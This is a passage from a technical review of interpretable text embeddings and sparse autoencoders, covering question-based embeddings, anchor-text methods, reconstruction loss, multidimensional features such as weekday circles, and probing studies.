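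After fine-tuning, using the categories did not reduce performance on the two sentiment tests. Lin and Morency present this as interpretability without any loss of performance, but their own check suggests that the category scores matched their labels less well after fine-tuning. Six people rated how strongly each category applied to each of 100 lines of dialogue. The scores agreed with these ratings better than ordinary word counts did before fine-tuning, but worse than word counts afterward.

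Lin and Morency say that the reason for the equal performance isn't obvious. Plausibly, fine-tuning fills the embedding with information about the answer. The BERT experiments in the previous section showed that two or three entries can then be enough to classify a text. Almost any 52 scores calculated from such an embedding would preserve the answer, whatever their labels. A score called "family" could mostly record whether the speaker is happy. If so, the equal performance is not evidence that the categories explain the prediction.

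### Embeddings made of yes/no questions

Categories and opposites limit the coordinates to single words. A question can express something more specific, and language models can now answer almost any question about a text. The basic method is simple:

1. Write a list of yes/no questions, such as "Does the text mention time?"
2. Give a language model the text together with each question.
3. Record 1 for every "yes" and 0 for every "no". The list of answers is the embedding.

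*Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions* introduced this method as QA-Emb and tested it in neuroscience, where researchers want to know which properties of language different parts of the brain respond to. Three people listened to more than 20 hours of podcast stories in a brain scanner, which measured activity at about 100,000 points in each brain. GPT-4 wrote 674 candidate questions, and two smaller language models answered them for the ten words leading up to each moment in the stories. The researchers fitted a linear model to predict brain activity from the answers and tested it on held-out stories.

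The correlation between predicted and measured activity averaged 0.116. This is low, but scanner data are noisy and much of the brain is not involved in language. The average was 26% higher than that of an older readable embedding with 985 features, each based on how often words occur with one particular word. It was 5% higher than BERT's and 7% lower than the best Llama model's.

The researchers also looked for a shorter list. Just 29 questions gave a correlation of 0.122, compared with 0.118 for all 985 older features. This comparison covers one person, whose brain activity was the easiest of the three to predict. The full method reached about 0.136 for the same person, so shortening the list made the predictions noticeably worse. Still, the 29 questions and their weights completely describe the predictive model, and a neuroscientist can read them and check them against what is already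 known. For example, the weights for a question about physical settings were high in areas known to respond to places.

QA-Emb did much worse at search than BM25, an old word-matching formula. GPT-4 wrote 2,000 questions about search topics, and the researchers used the answers to match 3,000 test queries to the right documents among 5,210. They scored each query by the reciprocal of the right document's rank, so first place counts as 1 and second place as 0.5. QA-Emb averaged 0.45, BM25 averaged 0.77, and the two together averaged 0.80. So the answers contain some information that word matching misses, but they can't replace word matching.

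The answers can also be wrong. On 54 collections of yes/no questions, language models were fairly accurate on average but close to guessing on a few. One question was whether a text was about mathematics research. The models answered "yes" for most of the texts where the right answer was "no", which came from other quantitative sciences. A reader can catch such a mistake by reading the text.

### Finding the questions and predicting the answers

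Thousands of model calls for every text would be far too expensive for a large collection. Sun and colleagues made the method practical with a system called CQG-MBQA, which works in four steps:

1. Sort a large collection of texts into clusters with similar dense embeddings.
2. Show a language model some texts from one cluster and some from outside it, and request questions whose answer is "yes" only for the first group. Many of the outside texts come from neighbouring clusters, which forces the questions to be specific.
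3. Test each question on a few further texts, and drop weak questions and near-duplicates.
4. Have a language model answer the remaining questions for a sample of texts, and train a small network to predict these answers from the texts' dense embeddings.

After that, embedding a new text takes one run of the dense model and no further calls to a language model. In the version Oda and colleagues built, the small network for each question reduces the dense embedding's 1,024 entries to eight numbers, then combines these into the probability that the answer is "yes".

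### Anchor texts in place of questions

These embeddings need so many coordinates partly because a yes/no answer holds at most one bit of information. *LDIR* (Wang, Shen and Huang, 2025) uses fewer coordinates, each of which can take many values. Each coordinate is the cosine similarity between the text's dense embedding and that of a fixed "anchor text". The method chooses anchors by repeatedly picking a text as far as possible from those already chosen, so that they cover a wide range of topics.

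The table shows average scores for similarity, retrieval and clustering tasks, each with a maximum of 100. The similarity score is the rank correlation with human judgments of how similar two sentences are, multiplied by 100. QAEmb-MBQA combines questions in the style of QA-Emb with small networks that predict the answers.

| Representation | Coordinates | Similarity | Clustering | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
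| Bag-of-words | 28,996 | 56.22 | 10.61 | 23.95 |
| QAEmb-MBQA | 10,654 | 65.20 | 29.02 | 17.19 |
| CQG-MBQA | 9,614 | 77.60 | 35.48 | 29.97 |
| LDIR, 200 anchors | 200 | 81.99 | 38.39 | 45.57 |
| LDIR, 500 anchors | 500 | 82.82 | 38.67 | 46.68 |
| AnglE, the dense encoder behind these LDIR results | 1,024 | 85.93 | 42.11 | 56.19 |

LDIR with 500 anchors scores 4% lower than its encoder on similarity, 8% lower on clustering and 17% lower on retrieval. CQG-MBQA loses nearly half of the dense score on retrieval and does worse than BM25 (43.23). The larger losses on retrieval are consistent with the lower bound on the number of dimensions search embeddings need, and with the finding that retrieval scores fall first when researchers shorten dense vectors.

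Wang and colleagues point out that LDIR's similarity score beats those of several well-known dense models, including an OpenAI model with 1,536 entries, which scores 82.31. But this mostly reflects the strength of AnglE, the encoder LDIR uses, so we have to compare LDIR with its encoder to measure how much performance it loses by making its coordinates readable. Wang and colleagues also built LDIR on two other encoders. With 500 anchors, LDIR kept between 71% and 90% of the encoder's retrieval score across all three. Its average score was higher than its encoder's only once, by half a point on clustering.

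The shorter vectors can't explain all of this loss. In the deletion experiments, most models kept about 95% of their retrieval score with a random half of their entries, and 500 is about half of AnglE's 1,024. The comparison is rough, because the models and test collections differ. One likely cause is that similarities to anchors tend to be high across the board. Wang and colleagues give the example of a paper on recognising names in text and a paper on antenna design, scored against four anchors:

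| Anchor topic | Paper on names in text | Paper on antennas |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting names and relations from text | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| Detecting emotions in tutoring dialogue | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| An antenna for wireless services | 0.38 | 0.69 |
| Another antenna design | 0.36 | 0.66 |

The largest numbers are where we would expect them. But the two papers' cosine similarity on these four coordinates is 0.85, although they have almost nothing in common. A few hundred well-spread anchors should separate texts better than four, but they would not remove the shared background.

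It is also unclear why the paper on names scores 0.53 for tutoring dialogue. The two texts could be similar because both concern language processing, because both are research papers, or because they are about equally long. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their coordinates are less explicit than answers to questions. They tried to fix this by using separate encoders for grammar, meaning, sentiment and logical inference, so that each score would measure one kind of similarity. This version averaged 61.4 on three of the similarity tests, compared with 80.8 for ordinary LDIR with 200 anchors.

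### What cognitive load measures

Cognitive load, the number of questions with the answer "yes" for both texts, also helps determine the similarity score. With yes/no vectors, cosine similarity is

(questions with "yes" for both) / √(number of "yes" for text 1 × number of "yes" for text 2)

Suppose the answer is "yes" to 600 questions for one text and 500 for another, and 449 of these are shared. The cosine similarity is 449 divided by the square root of 600 × 500, or about 0.82. The 449 shared questions show what the texts have in common, but to understand why the score isn't higher, a reader would also need to check the 151 questions with "yes" only for the first text and the 51 with "yes" only for the second. The usual measure of a reader's effort leaves these out, so it understates the effort needed to explain how two texts differ.

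The measure does not apply directly to LDIR, because nearly every anchor has some similarity to every text. Wang and colleagues set each text's 25 highest similarities to 1 and the rest to 0. With 500 anchors, this gave a load of 14, compared with 449 for CQG-MBQA, but lowered LDIR's similarity score from 82.82 to 75.87. This rule caps the load at 25, so the low figure is partly due to that choice. Each of the 14 items is also a text that the reader has to compare with two others, which is probably harder than reading a question.

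### Four levels of questions

Oda and colleagues studied how the number of questions affects both performance and cognitive load. They sorted about 6.8 million texts into 40 clusters, split each cluster into five, and repeated the split twice more. Then they generated questions for the clusters at each level. The first level has few, general questions, and the fourth has many specific ones. The scores below count an answer as "yes" when its predicted probability exceeds 0.5:

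| Level | Questions | Similarity | Clustering | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 213 | 66.9 | 26.3 | 6.4 |
| 2 | 861 | 74.3 | 32.6 | 16.7 |
| 3 | 3,462 | 78.8 | 36.9 | 27.3 |
| 4 | 13,914 | 79.3 | 38.0 | 31.6 |
| Dense embedding (AnglE) | 1,024 entries | 85.9 | 42.1 | 56.2 |

For similarity, the third level uses a quarter as many questions as the fourth and is nearly as good. Retrieval keeps improving with more questions, but even at the fourth level it is still far below the dense embedding. General questions can separate medical texts from legal ones, but a search has to pick out one medical text among many.

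Oda and colleagues extended the cognitive load measure to clustering and retrieval. They count the questions answered "yes" for every text in a cluster or, in a search, for both the query and the top result. In all three tasks, better performance came with a higher load. From the third level to the fourth, the load rose steeply while performance improved only slightly, so they recommend the third level as the best compromise. This is reasonable for similarity, but on retrieval the third level scores 4.3 points lower than the fourth level's 31.6 in the table.

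The threshold for a "yes" creates a similar trade-off. Raising it always reduced the load, but performance was best at about 0.3 and fell at higher thresholds. A low threshold can also make the system record a "yes" where a person would say "no", so the best-scoring threshold may produce less accurate coordinates than a stricter one.

Their main improvement changes only what the reader sees. Each specific question has a "parent", the question at the level above that it most strongly implies. The system calculates similarity with the specific questions and then shows the reader their parents, listing each parent once. If 40 shared questions have 12 different parents, the load falls from 40 to 12 and the score stays the same. The load fell most at the deeper levels and at low thresholds, where it had been highest.

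The reader loses some accuracy in exchange. Oda and colleagues checked the parent questions with a language model trained to judge whether one statement implies another. For many pairs of levels, more than 67% of the specific questions implied the general ones, so up to a third may not. In one of their examples, two texts about low blood pressure share a "yes" to "Is the information provided related to health or medical conditions?" The system replaces this with a vaguer question about whether the article discusses physical or anatomical concepts. A "yes" to the first question doesn't strictly imply a "yes" to the second, because an article about health insurance could satisfy only the first.

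Oda and colleagues also tested whether general questions work better than an equal number of specific ones, by comparing the questions at a higher level with random samples of specific questions. At a threshold of 0.3, the similarity scores differed little. At 0.7, the general questions did better, especially when there were few of them, because the answer to a very specific question is nearly always "no". Oda and colleagues did not ask people to use the explanations, and they say a fuller human evaluation is still needed.

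### Describing a dense vector or replacing it

Almost all of these systems calculate their readable coordinates from dense embeddings. POLAR and Word Equations convert existing word vectors, SenteCon and LDIR measure distances between dense embeddings, and the later question systems use a small network to predict every answer from a dense embedding. Explaining why such a system answered "yes" to a question therefore requires explaining how the network uses 1,024 unlabeled numbers. The original version of QA-Emb asks a language model each question directly, but that model also computes its answers with dense hidden states.

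A re-description can be useful if it is accurate, but good benchmark scores don't establish that, because they measure how much information the coordinates preserve. *Interpreting Embedding Spaces by Conceptualization* (Simhi and Markovitch, 2022) illustrates this with a thought experiment. If we labeled each entry of a dense embedding with a random English word, a classifier would perform exactly as before and every coordinate would have a readable name, but the embedding would be no more interpretable because the names would be arbitrary.

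Simhi and Markovitch's own system scores texts by their similarity to the names of Wikipedia categories, so its labels needed a separate test. They trained a classifier on the original embeddings, then showed three people only the top three categories for each text and asked them to guess which of two classes it belonged to. The classifier had got at least half of these texts right and the rest wrong, so people couldn't match it just by answering correctly. Their majority vote agreed with the classifier on 65% to 85% of the texts, depending on the collection, compared with about 50% for guessing. The category names therefore conveyed some of the information in the embeddings, but far from all of it.

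Such a system can use the readable vector for the task itself, or use the dense vector for the task and the readable one only to explain the results. If the readable vector performs the task, the explanation refers to the numbers that produced the result, but a search engine built this way with Oda and colleagues' questions would score 31.6, compared with 56.2 for the dense one. Searching with the dense vector keeps the full performance, but the two vectors often rank documents differently, so the explanation may not be the reason a document came first. The performance gap is much smaller for tasks such as judging sentence similarity, which makes the readable vector more attractive for those tasks.

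One clear advantage of questions over the other kinds of coordinate is that a person can check the answers against the text without knowing anything about the network that produced them. This is easiest when the terms have agreed definitions. A 2026 system by Tang and colleagues, which Oda and colleagues cite, may have this advantage because it embeds biomedical texts with questions grounded in an ontology (a formal catalogue of a field's concepts and how they relate).

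### Building the readable parts into the model

*iBERT* (Anand, Alshomary and McKeown, 2025) partly answers the objection by training a new model from scratch. The model has eight "sense vectors" for every token, which do not depend on context. A transformer takes the sentence and computes a weight for each sense of each token. The output for a token is the weighted sum of these sense vectors, so we can trace any output back to particular senses of particular words, and remove a sense to see what changes.

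They trained an ordinary BERT on the same text for comparison, and then trained both models to recognise writing styles. The table gives results for inputs of up to 128 tokens:

| Test | BERT | iBERT, weighted mix of senses | iBERT, strongest sense only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify a style among many | 31.6 | 38.3 | 28.5 |
| Tell opposite styles apart | 91.5 | 92.8 | 88.7 |
| Decide whether two texts have the same author | 60.6 | 58.2 | 59.0 |

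With a mix of senses, iBERT did better than BERT on both style tests and slightly worse on authorship, where the gap widened to about four points on longer inputs. Keeping only the strongest sense for the whole text makes the explanation shorter, but it lowered both style scores below BERT's.

The gains also depended on the training labels. When the labels recorded only who wrote each text, iBERT's score for telling opposite styles apart fell to about 7, and BERT's fell to 27.5. Both are below the 50 expected from guessing between two options, so something other than style, such as topic, probably determined the answers. Anand and colleagues suggest that BERT scored higher because it mixes style with content and could use topic as a clue.

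iBERT shows that a model with traceable parts can match or beat a dense model of similar size on some tasks, but its evidence comes only from writing style. The sense vectors are themselves dense and come without labels, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each one represents. The weights on the senses also come from an ordinary transformer, and explaining why a particular sense received a high weight would mean interpreting that transformer's hidden states.

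## Replacing a model's hidden states with sparse features

Most of the interpretable embeddings in the previous section start from a list of items whose meanings people already know. A sparse autoencoder instead learns its directions from a language model's hidden states, and researchers work out afterwards what each one means. They can also replace the original hidden state in the model with its sparse description. If the model then predicts text much worse, the description has left out something the model uses.

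### How a sparse autoencoder works

An autoencoder is a network that passes its input through an intermediate layer and then reproduces that input. In classic autoencoders, this layer is narrower than the input, so the network compresses. *Position* (2025), which argues for using sparse autoencoders to discover unknowns, notes that such a network can do no better than PCA if it is linear. A sparse autoencoder's intermediate layer can be far wider than the input, but only a few of its entries may be non-zero at once.

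For a hidden state x, the calculation has four steps:

1. **Encoder.** Calculate a score for every coordinate in the dictionary: a = W_enc(x − b) + c. The matrix W_enc and the vectors b and c come from training.
2. **Sparsity rule.** Set most of the scores to zero. The result, z, is the sparse description.
3. **Decoder.** Calculate the reconstruction: x̂ = W_dec z + b. Each column of W_dec is one learned direction, so this adds up the active directions, each multiplied by its strength.
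4. **Loss.** During training, adjust the weights to reduce ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the entries of z). The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction, and λ sets how heavily the second term penalizes activity.

In the simplest design, the sparsity rule sets negative scores to zero and the penalty pushes more of the scores to zero. But the penalty also shrinks scores that should be large, as Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. They use a rule called TopK, which keeps the k largest scores and needs no penalty. Another rule, JumpReLU, gives each coordinate its own learned threshold and leaves any score above it unchanged, so the number of active coordinates can vary from token to token. Some researchers also change the first term of the loss so that the autoencoder learns to preserve the model's predictions instead of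 the hidden state, according to *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025).

Take the earlier example of a two-entry vector that has to store three features. Let "plural" have the direction (1, 0), "female" (0, 1) and "royal" (0.8, 0.6). We can leave out b and c and use the same directions in the encoder and decoder. The score for each feature is then the dot product of its direction with the hidden state, and the sparsity rule keeps only the largest score:

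| True content | Hidden state | Plural score | Female score | Royal score | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × royal | (1.6, 1.2) | 1.6 | 1.2 | **2.0** | (1.6, 1.2) |
| 2 × royal + 1 × plural | (2.6, 1.2) | 2.6 | 1.2 | **2.8** | (2.24, 1.68) |

In the first row, all three scores are positive because the directions overlap. The sparsity rule removes the two false readings, and the reconstruction is perfect. In the second row, the squared error is 0.36, only about 4% of the hidden state's squared length, but "plural" is missing from the description. A reconstruction can therefore be numerically close to the original and still lack a property the model needs. Keeping the two largest scores would not help, because each includes some of the other feature, so the reconstructed vector would be far too long. A trained encoder can correct for some of this overlap, and overlaps are much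 smaller in vectors with thousands of entries.

The next table shows the effect on the four counts for GPT-2, using the autoencoder settings in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*:

| Count | Hidden state | Sparse description |
|---|---|---|
| Width | 768 | 3,072 |
| Dictionary size | no named coordinates | 3,072 |
| Active coordinates | nearly all 768 | 64 |
| Intrinsic dimension | far below the width | about the same, if the reconstruction is accurate |

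These dictionaries are small compared with the one Gao and colleagues built for GPT-4, which has 16 million coordinates. Many coordinates in a large dictionary are unusable because they stop activating during training. Gao and colleagues mention an autoencoder with 34 million coordinates, of which only 12 million were still active. By changing the starting weights and the loss, they reduced the share of inactive coordinates in their own largest dictionary to 7%.

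Even 64 active coordinates per token are a lot to read. A 20-token sentence would have 1,280 at one layer, though many would repeat. Researchers usually have a language model label each coordinate after reading passages where it is active. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) scored such labels by how well a second language model could use them to predict the coordinate's activity on other text. Sparse features scored higher on average than principal components or the hidden state's original entries, although the advantage shrank in later layers. A label can score well even if it is too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" covers every case where the feature is active but also many where it is not, yet it scored well under an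 earlier version of this method.

### What the model loses when researchers insert the reconstruction

To run the replacement test, researchers run a language model on a text up to a chosen layer, replace each hidden state with its reconstruction from sparse features, and then run the remaining layers. They compare the resulting prediction loss with the model's normal loss. When Cunningham and colleagues did this at one layer of Pythia-70M, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. A perplexity of 40 means roughly that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 40 equally likely tokens.

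A raw increase in loss is hard to judge, so many papers report the share of loss recovered:

1 − (loss with reconstruction − normal loss) / (loss with zeros − normal loss)

Here "loss with zeros" is the model's loss when the hidden state is replaced by a vector of zeros. This makes the model perform so badly that even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison. For example, if the normal loss is 2.0 and the loss with zeros is 12.0, a reconstruction that raises the loss to 2.18 recovers 98.2% of the difference.

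Gao and colleagues' 16-million-coordinate autoencoder recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's loss by this measure. But they preferred to measure how much computation it would take to train an ordinary language model to the same loss as GPT-4 with its reconstructed hidden states. This was 10% of the computation used to train GPT-4. Loss falls slowly as training computation grows, so a small increase in loss can correspond to a large reduction in computation. Although the result is from 2024 and GPT-4 is now long out of date, it shows that a seemingly excellent reconstruction can undo most of the benefit of a large training run.

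Later studies measure the damage in other ways, so we can't update the 10% figure directly, but they do show several ways to reduce the damage. One is to train the autoencoder on a narrower domain. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained autoencoders for two Gemma 2 models on about 195,000 medical questions and answers. These explained 15–20% more of the variance in the hidden states than general-purpose autoencoders did, and recovered more of the loss. O'Neill and colleagues argue that a general dictionary uses its capacity on common patterns. They cite Claude 3 Sonnet, which could list every London borough, although a dictionary of 34 million coordinates had features for only about 60% of them. Part of the gain from medical training may come from the uniform format of the texts, and a medical dictionary describes only part of the model.

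Allowing more active coordinates also helps. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders for Qwen3 models with dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 coordinates. In Qwen3-1.7B, increasing the active coordinates from 80 to 160 generally improved the model's predictions after replacement but barely changed the share of variance explained. The model kept most of its performance when they replaced hidden states in the first two layers, much less in the next few layers, and gradually more in later ones.

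*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, from November 2026, explains why the share of variance explained can be a poor guide. As in Pythia-160M, most of the variance in many models' middle layers lies along one direction, because a few entries take huge values on certain tokens. In GPT-2, this direction accounts for 97% of the variance. The autoencoder reproduces it almost perfectly but misses about 14% of the remaining variance, or only 0.4% of the total. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the autoencoder explains 99.96% of the total variance but misses 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

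The remedy is to remove the dominant direction before training the autoencoder and add it back to the reconstruction. With the same number of active coordinates, this change reduced the damage to the model's predictions by up to 44%. It also reduced the error outside the dominant direction by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B, but by less than 5% in the other models tested. With 64 active coordinates, the standard autoencoders in this study missed 12–33% of the variance outside the dominant direction, and the remedy left much of that variance unexplained.

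The study also casts doubt on whether the learned features belong to the model. The researchers ranked GPT-2's features by how much the loss rose when they removed each one. When they retrained the autoencoder from a different random start, an average of 47 of the top 50 features had no close match, because many combinations of features can add up to the same dominant direction. Removing that direction raised the share of top-50 features with a match to 73–99.5% in the affected models. But across whole dictionaries, only 44–68% of features had a match, so much of any one dictionary still depends on the random start.

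### How sparse the description should be

Cunningham and colleagues varied the weight on the sparsity penalty and plotted the average number of active features against the variance left unexplained. The curve was smooth, with no bend where adding more active features suddenly stops reducing the unexplained variance by much. We might expect such a bend if hidden states were built from a definite number of features. They take its absence as some evidence that there is no single correct way to divide hidden states into sparse features, though they say many more experiments are needed to confirm this.

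Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the errors of their GPT-4 autoencoders. It gives these values for the share of variance that the reconstruction misses:

| Active coordinates | 131,072 in dictionary | 16.8 million in dictionary | Unlimited dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 42% | 30% | 20% |
| 128 | 34% | 23% | 18% |

The last column is an extrapolation. In the formula, the error falls toward a floor of about 0.27/k^0.085 as the dictionary grows, where k is the number of active coordinates. Doubling k lowers this floor by only about 6%. Gao and colleagues had not expected a floor and suggest that it may exist because hidden states also contain other kinds of structure, or unstructured noise.

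The formula can't hold at the extremes. With an infinite dictionary, every possible hidden state could have its own coordinate. One active coordinate would then give a perfect reconstruction, but as Gao and colleagues point out, we would learn nothing about the model's structure. Reconstruction also becomes trivial when about as many coordinates are active as the hidden state has entries. Any useful setting is somewhere in between, but we can't find it from the error curve. Ayonrinde and colleagues propose choosing the setting with the shortest total description, though researchers choose that criterion themselves rather than derive it from the data.

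### The part that sparse features miss

The part of a hidden state that a sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct might consist of rare features that a larger dictionary would include. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this by studying the error vector x − x̂ in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. They fit a linear function to predict the error vector from the original hidden state, and it accounted for 15% to 72% of the error, depending on the autoencoder. The size of the error was even easier to predict. Larger autoencoders also mostly had large errors on the same tokens as smaller ones.

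The linear part of the error is the part that the formula predicts, and the nonlinear part is the rest. As dictionaries grew, the linear part shrank, as we would expect if it contained features the smaller dictionaries had missed. In the middle layers, the nonlinear part stayed about the same size over several orders of magnitude of dictionary size, as long as the number of active coordinates didn't change. In other layers it fell slightly.

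Engels and colleagues then trained new autoencoders on the two parts of one autoencoder's error. These left 59% of the variance unexplained in the nonlinear part and 54% in the linear part. Features from the nonlinear part also scored about five percentage points lower on an automated test of interpretability than those from the linear part. The differences are modest and come from a single original autoencoder, but they are consistent with the scaling results. Adding back either part reduced the prediction loss roughly in proportion to its size, so the nonlinear part also affects the model's predictions.

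Engels and colleagues found that a better encoder helped little. Searching for the best combination of existing directions for each hidden state reduced the total error by 3–5% and hardly changed the nonlinear part. Autoencoders from earlier points in the model could predict up to about 10% of the total error. Engels and colleagues conclude that larger dictionaries may not be the only or best way to explain more of a model's behavior. O'Neill and colleagues' medical autoencoders, which left a smaller but more purely nonlinear error, are consistent with this.

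Predicting the linear part doesn't make it interpretable, because the formula uses every entry of the original hidden state. Anyone who uses the formula to recover what the sparse features miss is relying on a dense vector again.

### Days of the week in a circle

Another problem arises even when the reconstruction is accurate. A sparse autoencoder gives each feature a single direction and strength, but some features may need two numbers or more. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. If we place them evenly around a circle of radius 1, their positions are:

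| Day | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 |

The horizontal coordinate alone can't distinguish Tuesday from Sunday or Thursday from Friday. Tilting the axis slightly would separate all seven days but put them in the wrong order. Numbering the days from 1 to 7 would keep them in order but put Sunday and Monday at opposite ends. On the circle, moving two days later is always a turn of about 103 degrees, whether we start on Tuesday or Saturday, and no single coordinate preserves this.

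Some features described by two numbers can be broken into simpler ones. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation splits it into parts that vary independently, or into simpler parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude might be independent parts of a place's location, and a model might store dog breeds as separate features that are never active together. The weekday circle is different because, however we rotate the axes, knowing a point's horizontal position leaves at most two possible vertical positions.

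Researchers have looked for multidimensional features by grouping similar directions in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, reconstructing hidden states from one group at a time, and examining the resulting shapes. An autoencoder could describe a circle with two directions, but both would usually have to be active at once. The sparsity penalty discourages this, so the autoencoder tends to learn many similar directions that each cover part of the circle. Using this method, they found circles for weekdays and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and for the years of the 20th century in GPT-2.

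They also checked whether models use the circles. Llama 3 8B correctly answered 143 of 144 month questions such as "Four months from January is", and Mistral 7B answered 125. They changed a hidden state's position on the circle to that of another day or month and replaced the rest of the hidden state with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire hidden state. Trying other positions in the circle's plane showed that Mistral 7B determines the day from the angle. Finding a circle doesn't by itself show that a model can calculate with it, since GPT-2 has the same circles but correctly answered only 10 of the 144 month questions.

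A dictionary can still have readable coordinates for "Monday" and "Tuesday", but their labels don't show that the days form a cycle or that the model calculates by moving around it. The reader has to interpret the coordinates as a group, which conflicts with the requirement that each feature be understandable on its own. It is unclear how common this is. The three GPT-2 circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th among 1,000 groups on Engels and colleagues' combined measure of irreducibility. The researchers found few other multi-dimensional features they could interpret, and they don't know whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

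### Sparse features as inputs to classifiers

Incomplete features could still be useful if they isolate the concepts that matter for a task. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this with probes, which are small classifiers that predict a property from a hidden state. They collected 113 sets of yes/no questions, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page. For each set, they trained a probe on the 16 or 128 sparse coordinates whose averages differed most between "yes" and "no" examples. They compared these probes with five standard methods, including logistic regression on the dense hidden state.

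Trying many sparse probes and reporting the best could make them look good by luck. So Kantamneni and colleagues simulated a practitioner who picks whichever method does best on validation data, and checked whether access to sparse probes improved the results on separate test data. With plenty of training data, the practitioner chose sparse probes for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. The researchers expected sparse features to help more when examples were few, unbalanced or mislabeled, because a short list of meaningful concepts should be harder to overfit. But sparse probes brought no meaningful average improvement in any of these settings.

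Sparse probes also often did worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed from the training texts, for example by being in another language. The features' readable labels helped a little. For a probe meant to detect the phrase "living room", a language model ranked the eight features by relevance, from mentions of living rooms down to scientific equipment. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the probe's score on the changed texts by 0.024, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

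Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar failure in 2025. They tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt that were not in the training data. Sparse autoencoders did worse at this than ordinary linear probes, which also need little compute. Partly because of this, the team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

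Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, replied that such experiments don't test whether the features are clear or complete. Even a perfect dictionary might not produce probes that generalize better, because a dense probe has access to the same information. Someone else in the discussion added that the model's concept of harmful intent might differ slightly from the one in the test labels. A feature that captured the model's concept exactly would then be marked wrong wherever the two differed.

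These are good reasons not to judge the features themselves by probing results. A member of the DeepMind team answered that a slightly lower score would have been acceptable, but the large gap suggested the autoencoders had failed to find the right concept. The team also based its decision on other failed applications and on known defects, such as missing features. Newer autoencoders reproduce hidden states more accurately at the same sparsity, but *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a companion to Kantamneni and colleagues' paper, warns that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to practical usefulness.

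Marks thinks a fairer test is to let people use the labels to decide which features a classifier may rely on. Marks and others had earlier used this approach to stop an occupation classifier from relying on gender, without any examples in which gender and occupation were separated. Deleting gendered words was later found to work well too. Marks accepts that this makes the result less impressive but still thinks the approach could help where no such shortcut exists.

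### Discovering patterns in text

Sparse features have been more successful when nobody knows in advance what to look for. Jiang and colleagues' toolkit, first released in December 2025, uses them to analyze collections of text. As Llama 3.3 70B processes a document, the toolkit records the highest value each of the autoencoder's 65,536 coordinates reaches on any token. These values form a single vector that represents the whole document.

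Comparing two collections means finding the features that are active in many documents of one and few of the other. Using this method, Jiang and colleagues found that Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions more often than nine other leading models did. The differences they found were larger on average than those a language model found by reading the texts directly, and the method cost between an eighth and a half as much. In another test, they hid ten texts with unusual combinations of traits, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 others. They found these combinations using the sparse features, while a language model found them only in some orderings of the documents.

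The toolkit also found a pattern in the training data of Tulu-3, an open language model. Features for mathematics and lists in the prompts tended to occur with a feature for hope in the answers, because many answers contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". Jiang and colleagues then wrote new prompts and confirmed that Tulu-3 had learned to produce the phrase. A problem with several parts and a named character could trigger it even when the problem was about programming. These tests are stronger evidence than the correlation alone because they checked a prediction about the model's behavior.

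For search, the toolkit works best at finding texts by properties they have but don't mention. Given the query "model stuck in repetitive loop", a dense embedding found a document about loops, while the sparse features found one that kept repeating the same words. Across six collections, sparse features generally matched or beat dense embeddings on such queries, and combining the two worked better still. The standard search tests in which readable embeddings lost so much accuracy use quite different queries.

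The toolkit takes more computation than dense embeddings, its features don't measure general similarity as well, and Jiang and colleagues had to rewrite some poor labels. In several of the tests, a language model judged whether the findings were correct. The toolkit uses the features to describe texts, many written by other models, so its success doesn't depend on whether Llama itself calculates with these features or on how much of the hidden state they leave out.

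## Language models trained to use named concepts

Developers can build readable coordinates into a model and train it to predict through them, whereas the replacement experiments all started from models trained without regard to readability. The main question is how much accuracy such models lose, and some researchers argue that they need not lose any.

### Whether interpretability must cost accuracy

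The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made a well-known argument for this view in 2019. For many data sets, a large number of models are about equally accurate. Statisticians call this collection the Rashomon set. If it is large and varied, it may well include a model that people can understand, which can then be chosen without losing accuracy. One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It can draw on more than 130 items of information, but a short list of rules based on age, sex and previous offences was about as accurate.

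The inputs in that example, such as age, already mean something, but a language model has to work out its own features from tokens, so there may be no short rule to find. The size of the Rashomon set also makes it harder to explain models after training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) points out that equally accurate models can work in different ways, so a correct explanation of one may be false for another. The paper addresses this by fixing the list of concepts before training.

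Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, make a more formal case against a necessary trade-off. They consider a user with a fixed vocabulary and limited time, who can understand a model under three conditions:

1. The model's score for a concept rises whenever the user's own judgment of it would rise.
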